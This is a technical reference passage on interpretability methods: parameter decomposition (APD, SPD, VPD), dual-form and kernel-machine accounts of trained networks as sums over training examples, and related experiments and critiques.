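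Braun and colleagues considered APD suitable only for toy models. Each component is as large as the whole network, and finding the correct solution often took extensive tuning. Selecting too many components, for example, spread one function over several of them. Researchers can tell when to stop tuning only if they know what answer to expect, as they do for a toy model but not for a language model.

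### Decomposing the gradients

APD's selection step also relies on slopes, which can be misleading because the slope can be zero even when removing a part would change the output, as in the earlier example of integrated gradients.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decomposed the slopes themselves in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Their method, L3D, compares the network's output on each input with its output on another, randomly chosen input, and calculates the slope of the difference with respect to each weight. L3D then learns a set of directions in weight space, so that a few of them can approximately rebuild the slopes for each pair.

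L3D found one direction for each input in a network that compresses five inputs into two numbers. Its error in rebuilding the slopes was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between inputs that are active together. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output, and moving them far enough switched that output off.

Unlike APD's components, these directions don't have to add up to the network's weights. They indicate which small changes to the weights would affect how the network handles an input. That is useful for editing a network, but the directions aren't a list of its parts. Switching off a computation was harder in networks that respond to weight changes in more complicated ways.

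### Learning what can be removed

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, a method with the same aim as APD. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, whereas SPD removes components and measures the effect on the network's output. SPD makes two main changes to APD.

The first is that every component has rank one and belongs to a single weight matrix. Each component therefore takes much less memory. In a layer that connects 768 inputs to 3,072 hidden units, a full-sized component has about 2.4 million weights, while a rank-one component needs only 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more of these components than it has rows or columns. Any mechanism that needs several components has to be assembled from them afterwards.

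The second change is a learned estimate of each component's causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1. A small network calculates it from how strongly the current activations match the direction that the component reads. During training, SPD multiplies each component by a random number m between g and 1, so the matrix becomes

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ

where v_c is the direction that component c reads and u_c is the vector it adds. A component with importance 1 always stays intact. A component with importance 0 can be anywhere between fully present and absent, and the output should stay the same. A penalty pushes all the importances towards 0, so a component should keep a high value only if the network needs it.

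Random removal keeps the method from treating two components as unnecessary just because they cancel. Suppose they contribute +10 and −10 to an output, so that deleting both changes nothing. If they are instead multiplied by the random numbers 0.3 and 0.8, they contribute 3 − 8 = −5, and the output is wrong. The method then has to count both as important or learn different components.

On the compression network, SPD found the correct directions with a similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the correct ones. On the network with 100 functions, it split the incoming matrix into 100 components, as APD had done. APD had also split the outgoing matrix into about 100 components, one for each function, but SPD found 50 that were nearly all active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues count as one large component.

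The two matrices probably differ because one reads from a space with far more dimensions than the other. The network places its 100 inputs in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where each component can read one input and almost nothing else. The hidden layer has only 50 dimensions, so 100 reading directions would have to overlap, and even a single active input would trigger many of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD's answer is correct and that APD selected an unsuitable number of components. But they did not know beforehand which answer to expect, and SPD also splits the outgoing matrix into about 100 components if the penalty on importance is too strong. Their best argument for 50 components is that the stronger penalty made the output less accurate. This argument doesn't depend on already knowing the answer, but the user still has to decide how much accuracy to trade for fewer active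 parts.

### What the toy network computes

The trained network may not have been computing 100 functions at all. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its low error to the path around the hidden layer. The network represents its inputs by random directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so this path returns a slightly mixed version of the inputs, x − Mx, instead of x. The hidden layer therefore has to supply

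(x + ReLU(x)) − (x − Mx) = ReLU(x) + Mx

The matrix M was an unintended part of the task. To test its effect, Bhagat and colleagues trained an equivalent one-hidden-layer network without the extra path and chose M themselves. They compared it with the simple solution that ignores half of the 100 functions. The average squared error for an ignored function is the average of ReLU(x)² for x between −1 and 1, which is 1/6. The average over all 100 functions is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083.

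With M = 0 and sparse inputs, the trained network never beat this figure. Its advantage grew with M, up to a point. A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as the researchers continued training it without M. Its units also read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions that mattered most in M. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the network was exploiting the mixing rather than computing more ReLU functions than it had units, although the weights they built from M alone did not fully match its error.

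This undermines the claim that each component computes one ReLU function. The comparison of units covered only the path from each input to its own output, so it left out the effects on other outputs, which make up M. It doesn't mean that APD and SPD split the incoming weights wrongly, since one component per input is a natural result whenever few inputs are active, whatever the network does with them.

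Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found a version of the network that seems to do what the original was meant to do. (Heimersheim also co-wrote the APD paper and the critique.) They removed the path around the hidden layer and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which makes large errors count for more. Suppose one solution has errors of 0 and 1 on two functions, and another has an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first solution and 1.28 for the second, so training on the square favours the first. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.82, so training on the fourth power favours the second.

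The network learned only half of the functions when trained on squared errors. When trained on the fourth powers of the errors, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution without shared units. Each function used five to seven units, and each unit served 10 to 12 functions. The group of units identified the function. When the researchers moved the activations produced by one input onto another input's group, the strongest output was always the second input's.

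The network only approximates the functions, and its outputs are systematically too small, which limits interference between functions that share units. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cannot fully explain its exact weights. The network is still a better test for parameter decomposition than the original, because they worked out its mechanism independently. They plan to run this test but have not yet reported results.

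### About ten thousand components in a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) extended SPD to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers into 38,912 rank-one components, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 components for each token.

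Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps SPD's random removals, but it also searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most and trains the components to withstand it. The search can weaken each component only to the extent that VPD has marked it as unimportant.

VPD also penalises components that are important too often. A rank-one component can serve two unrelated purposes, such as responding to one kind of text with a positive sign and another with a negative sign. If a component is fully important on n tokens, the new penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 666 for one component that is fully important on 100 tokens, but totals about 567 for two components that are each fully important on 50, so splitting the two purposes lowers the penalty.

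To test the result, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with different selections of components. The last column expresses each loss as the share of the original training after which the model had reached the same loss:

| Components used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
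| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The components don't quite add up to the original weights, and the small remainder accounts for the drop to 82.4%. Removing all the unimportant components did more harm than randomly weakening them, so together they must still contribute something that the importance estimates miss. The percentages are similar to the 10% for the sparse autoencoder in GPT-4. That autoencoder replaced only one layer, but the models are too different for the comparison to mean much.

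The deliberate attacks were more damaging. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original predictions after searches of different lengths:

| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would score at most 10.8 (using natural logarithms), so a long enough search made the model worse than uniform guessing. The components therefore fail the strict requirement that any combination of unimportant ones can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, which seems reasonable because thousands of individually negligible effects could add up if an attacker aligned them. But this argument doesn't settle how robust a decomposition must be to count as faithful.

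They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active parts. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had trained on each layer separately. When the training objectives matched, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, although it still did better when the test differed from the training objective.

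VPD and transcoders differed most clearly in how they used extra capacity. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times the original number of components, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders used nearly all their features, however many they were given. A transcoder can keep becoming sparser by adding narrower features. If VPD split a component into many near-copies and marked only one as important, random removal would leave several of the others partly on, and their combined effect would be too large. Because the number of active components is stable, researchers don't have to choose it arbitrarily, though VPD may not find the same ones each time.

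In one test of how easy the components were to interpret, a language model had to pick out the one text in a group that didn't activate a given component. It did about as well with components as with features from transcoders trained layer by layer, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. In the attention layers, most components spanned several attention heads, the separate units that make up such a layer. Removing one of these components reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once.

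Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to group components into larger mechanisms, but they rarely used it because they could interpret most components individually. In a feed-forward layer, each component still belongs to either the incoming or the outgoing matrix, so the method, like layer-wise analysis, doesn't explain what happens at the nonlinearity between the two matrices.

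## The output written as a sum over training examples

Gradient descent, the standard training method, builds each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, one for every training example at every step, so there is no need to search for rank-one components as in parameter decomposition. The dual form uses this sum to write a layer's output in terms of the training examples.

Suppose a linear layer computes y = Wx and receives the training input xₜ at step t. Gradient descent adds the matrix eₜxₜᵀ to W, where the error signal is

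eₜ = −η × ∂L/∂y

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If the weights start at W₀, the output for a new input x after T steps is

Wx = W₀x + e₁(x₁ · x) + … + e_T(x_T · x)

Each training input acts as a key and its error signal as a value. If x is perpendicular to every training input, the layer returns W₀x, the same output as before training.

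### Two training steps by hand

As an example, a layer has two inputs, one output and starting weights (1, 0). The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.5, so the error signal is half the difference between the target and the output.

| Step | Training input | Target | Output before the step | Error signal | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) |
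| 2 | (1, 0) | −2 | 2 | −2 | (0, 1) |

For the new input (2, 1), the final weights give an output of 1. In the dual form, the starting weights contribute 2. The first training example has a dot product of 3 with the new input and contributes 1 × 3 = 3. The second has a dot product of 2 and contributes −2 × 2 = −4. The sum is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, the same output as before.

Leaving out the first example would lower the final output by 2, not by its contribution of 3, because it would also change the error on the second example. The second step would then start from (1, 0) with an error signal of −1.5, and the final output would be −1.

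### The two layers of the network

In a one-hidden-layer network, each of the two linear maps has its own dual form. If h(x) is the hidden layer's activation vector, the output without biases is

f(x) = V₀h(x) + Σₜ eₜ (hₜ · h(x))

The key hₜ is the hidden vector that the network produced for example t during training, with the weights it had at that step. The finished network usually produces a different vector for the same example.

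The first layer's keys are the training inputs, and its values are the error signals that backpropagation sends to the hidden units. A ReLU unit receives no error signal when it is off, so under plain gradient descent its incoming weight vector is its starting vector plus a weighted sum of the training inputs for which it was on.

The nonlinearity still separates the two layers' sums. A training example has a term in the second layer's sum for f(x), but it also affects h(x) through the first layer, so that term leaves out part of the example's influence.

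These keys and values differ from the ones Geva and colleagues find in hidden units. Each of their pairs belongs to one hidden unit, spans both layers, and can be read from the finished model. The dual form has one pair per layer for every training example at every step, and these pairs come from the training run. The dual form also decomposes Geva's keys, because each key is a row of W.

### Which training examples match a new input

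The mathematics dates from the 1960s, but Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, appear to have been the first to use it to study deep networks. They recorded every input to every linear layer during training, then calculated the dot products of these recorded inputs with test inputs. They call these dot products attention weights.

Their image classifier had two hidden layers of 800 ReLU units, and so three linear layers. Training on MNIST took 3,000 steps with 128 pictures each, which gave 384,000 keys per layer, and the network reached 97% accuracy. The best-matching examples did not always belong to the right class. For one picture of a 6, some 0s matched as well as or better than the 6s. Irie and colleagues therefore added up the attention weights for each digit and checked which digit had the largest total:

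| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right: largest total for its answer | 75.1% | 78.8% | 84.7% |
| Network wrong: largest total for its answer | 49.5% | 52.9% | 60.1% |
| Network wrong: largest total for the true digit | 17.2% | 18.0% | 20.6% |

When the network makes a mistake, the totals agree with its answer more often than with the correct one, which suggests that they reflect something about its decisions. But the first layer's attention weights come from comparing raw pixels, so they don't depend on the network's weights. Most of the agreement in the table is already present at that layer, and only the increase in later layers reflects what the network learned.

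A large attention weight also doesn't imply a large contribution. In the two-step example, the second training input had the smaller dot product but the larger contribution. Irie and colleagues tried multiplying the attention weights by the length of the error signals and saw no consistent trend, presumably because a length has no sign. The dual form also provides signed contributions to individual logits, but they did not report these.

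They then trained a network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST together, with the same ten outputs for digits and clothing. For a picture of an ankle boot, which shares its output with the digit 9, the best matches in the first layer were other boots. In the last layer, the top three matches included handwritten digits, one of them a 9. Sharing outputs had evidently brought some unrelated pictures closer together in the hidden layers.

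In a third experiment, the network learned the digits first and then the clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. One picture of a 1 strongly matched earlier 1s, but it also matched dresses, which share their output with the digit 3. By the last layer the dresses had the largest total, and the network classified the picture as a 3.

Irie and colleagues point out that the dual form loses nothing, because the terms from the digits remain in the sum. Dropping the clothing terms from every layer would restore the earlier network. *Key-value memory in the brain* compares this to memories that people have stored but temporarily cannot retrieve. The comparison applies only to the full list of terms, because the final weights contain just the total, and nobody can separate the digit terms from it without the list.

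The language experiments used small recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. For the word "principal" in a sentence about a warship's role, the three best matches in the training text were "main", "secondary" and "primary", all in sentences about other warships' weapons. They did not include a sentence about the singer Nina Simone that had similar grammar. In a model that read one letter at a time, a phrase containing "a little d" matched "a single day", "a single dog" and "a single drop". These examples are suggestive, but Irie and colleagues did not measure how often such matches occur or whether they affected the predictions.

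### The need for a training record

The record for the MNIST network contains roughly 900 million numbers, while the network has about 1.3 million weights. Irie and colleagues estimate that the record for a single attention layer of GPT-3, a language model trained on 300 billion tokens, would take up 14 petabytes. If training is exactly repeatable, researchers could avoid storing the full record by rerunning training and keeping only the best matches and the totals. Neither storing the record nor rerunning training helps with a finished model whose training they cannot repeat.

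The other decompositions in this reference need only the network's weights and sometimes sample inputs. The dual form needs the training history, which the final weights do not determine, so two identical networks can have different explanations in terms of their training data. If the training inputs in the two-step example had been (1, 0) with target −1 and then (0, 1) with target 2, the error signals would have been −1 and 1, and the final weights would again be (0, 1). But for the new input (2, 1), the example (1, 0) would contribute −2 instead of −4.

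Weight decay offers a partial way around this for the last layer. If training minimises Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ‖V‖² and reaches a point where the slope is zero, then

V = −(1/(2λ)) Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂y) hᵢᵀ

The hidden vectors and errors here come from the finished network, so the calculation requires the training data but not the training history. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) describes a method of this kind by Yeh and colleagues. The method covers only the last layer and doesn't work on a model trained without the penalty.

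### A whole network as a kernel machine

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a claim about entire networks. A kernel machine predicts with a sum over training examples,

y = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where the kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs, and the coefficients aᵢ and b are constants.

His derivation treats training as continuous movement of the weights. At each moment, example i moves the weights along the gradient of its own output. This changes the output for x in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, the tangent kernel Kₜ(x, xᵢ). Adding up these changes over training gives

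f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where f₀ is the untrained network and Lᵢ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for example i. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with one output and no biases, the tangent kernel is

Kₜ(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′) + (x · x′) × Σⱼ vⱼ² gⱼ(x) gⱼ(x′)

The first term comes from changes to the outgoing weights vⱼ, and the second from changes to the incoming weights. The second term resembles Lakshminarayanan and Singh's kernel for gates, but multiplies the contribution of each shared active unit by vⱼ². Unlike the separate dual forms, this sum combines an example's effects through both layers.

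Domingos multiplied and divided each term by ∫Kₜ dt to obtain the form of a kernel machine. He calls this integral the path kernel because it follows the path of the weights during training. The coefficient aᵢ is then an average of −Lᵢ′, weighted by the tangent kernel.

This average depends on x, and so does the starting output b = f₀(x). Domingos acknowledged both points in a remark but kept the name. The dependence on x is a problem because almost any function fits the formula if its coefficients can change with the input. The average can also be misleading because the tangent kernel can be negative. For example, if Lᵢ′ is 1 while the kernel is 2, and then Lᵢ′ is 2 for an equal time while the kernel is −1, the weighted average is 0, although Lᵢ′ was never below 1.

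Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the coefficients' dependence on x difficult to interpret and prefer to leave the expression as an integral. They conclude that only the rate of change of the network's output is exactly a kernel machine. The tangent kernel helped them understand a network's predictions in simple tasks, but it was less useful when the network had to recover a shape from its boundary.

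Domingos also inferred that deep learning may not discover new representations, since a deep network compares gradients of a function whose form is fixed in advance. This seems too strong, because those gradients change as the weights change. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) notes that the best trained networks substantially outperform versions with a fixed random kernel. Representation learning may take the form of a change in the kernel.

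### Exact sums for finite steps

Real training moves the weights in finite steps, and the slopes change during each step. Suppose a single ReLU unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 is trained on the input 1 with target 3. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.25, one step raises both weights by 0.5, to 1.5, and the output rises from 1 to 2.25. Using the slopes at the start of the step, 1 for each weight, gives an increase of only 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1. Using their averages over the step, 1.25 each, gives the correct increase of 0.5 × (1.25 + 1.25) = 1.25.

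Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, apply this correction at every step. They keep the training example's gradient fixed and average the new input's gradient along the straight line between the old and new weights. This gives an exact sum, with a separate kernel machine for each step. On a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with three classes, averaging over 100 points per step reproduced the outputs to machine precision. A convolutional network trained on MNIST also needed careful averaging, because the gradients from the start of each step did not give an accurate match.

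The steps combine into one kernel machine only if the slope of the loss stays constant during training and the untrained network gives every input the same output. Bell and colleagues meet the first condition by counting the final conversion to log-probabilities as part of the network. The usual classification loss is then the negative of the output for the correct class, so its slope is always −1, and the size of the error becomes part of the kernel instead. They meet the second condition by starting the last layer's weights at zero. Their kernel also has to treat training examples and new inputs differently, because it averages the gradients of only the new inputs.

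Calculus guarantees that the terms add up to the network's output, so the fact that they do is no evidence that they are easy to understand. The kernel values did not track the distance between inputs. Bell and colleagues found that most contributions reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation, based on a wide range of the data. A prediction probably can't be traced to a few similar examples.

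### Uses since 2025

Most current networks are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. Guo and colleagues extend Domingos's formula to several of these optimisers, including Adam. Their version holds only for the average output over random training runs, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Their smoothness assumption also excludes ReLU networks.

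*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead extends the exact sum to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It gives a score to every combination of training example, weight and training step, with separate terms for weight decay. The scores can be summed over weights to get each example's contribution, or over examples to get each weight's. With 100 points per step, the scores reproduced every classification of three small networks. With ten, they reproduced only 74.8% of the classifications of a transformer trained on addition mod 113.

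That transformer grokked the task, meaning that it memorised the training examples first and generalised later. Eichin and colleagues used the scores to track this shift. The output layer had the most influence during memorisation, and the middle layers had the most as the network began to generalise. To test this, they copied the trained attention layer and first feed-forward matrix into an otherwise random network. This new network generalised within 200 steps, without memorising the examples first. In the original network, the influence of training examples on new ones began to follow a repeating pattern in a + b mod 113 after memorisation.

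They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the improvement until about step 60,000, after which attention layers became more important. But they had only 37 saved versions of the model, so they simulated one training step from each. They summed over the training examples before calculating the scores, so the result concerns layers rather than individual examples.

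Eichin and colleagues do not present the scores as causal explanations. On small image datasets, they tested how well the scores predicted the effect of training on different subsets of the data. The scores did about as well as TracIn, an older gradient-based method, and slightly worse than another, TRAK, but none of the three did well. One reason, shown in the two-step example, is that leaving out a training example changes the errors on later ones.

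In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) build networks that actually store a key and a value for each training example. They replace the dot product with more selective measures of similarity, including a version of softmax. The sum then no longer fits in a fixed-size matrix, so the model has to keep the stored pairs. They aim to improve learning rather than interpretability, and early results on image classification are promising. The model grows with every training step, but a hybrid that adds a pair only when an input is new enough matched its performance at a small fraction of the size.
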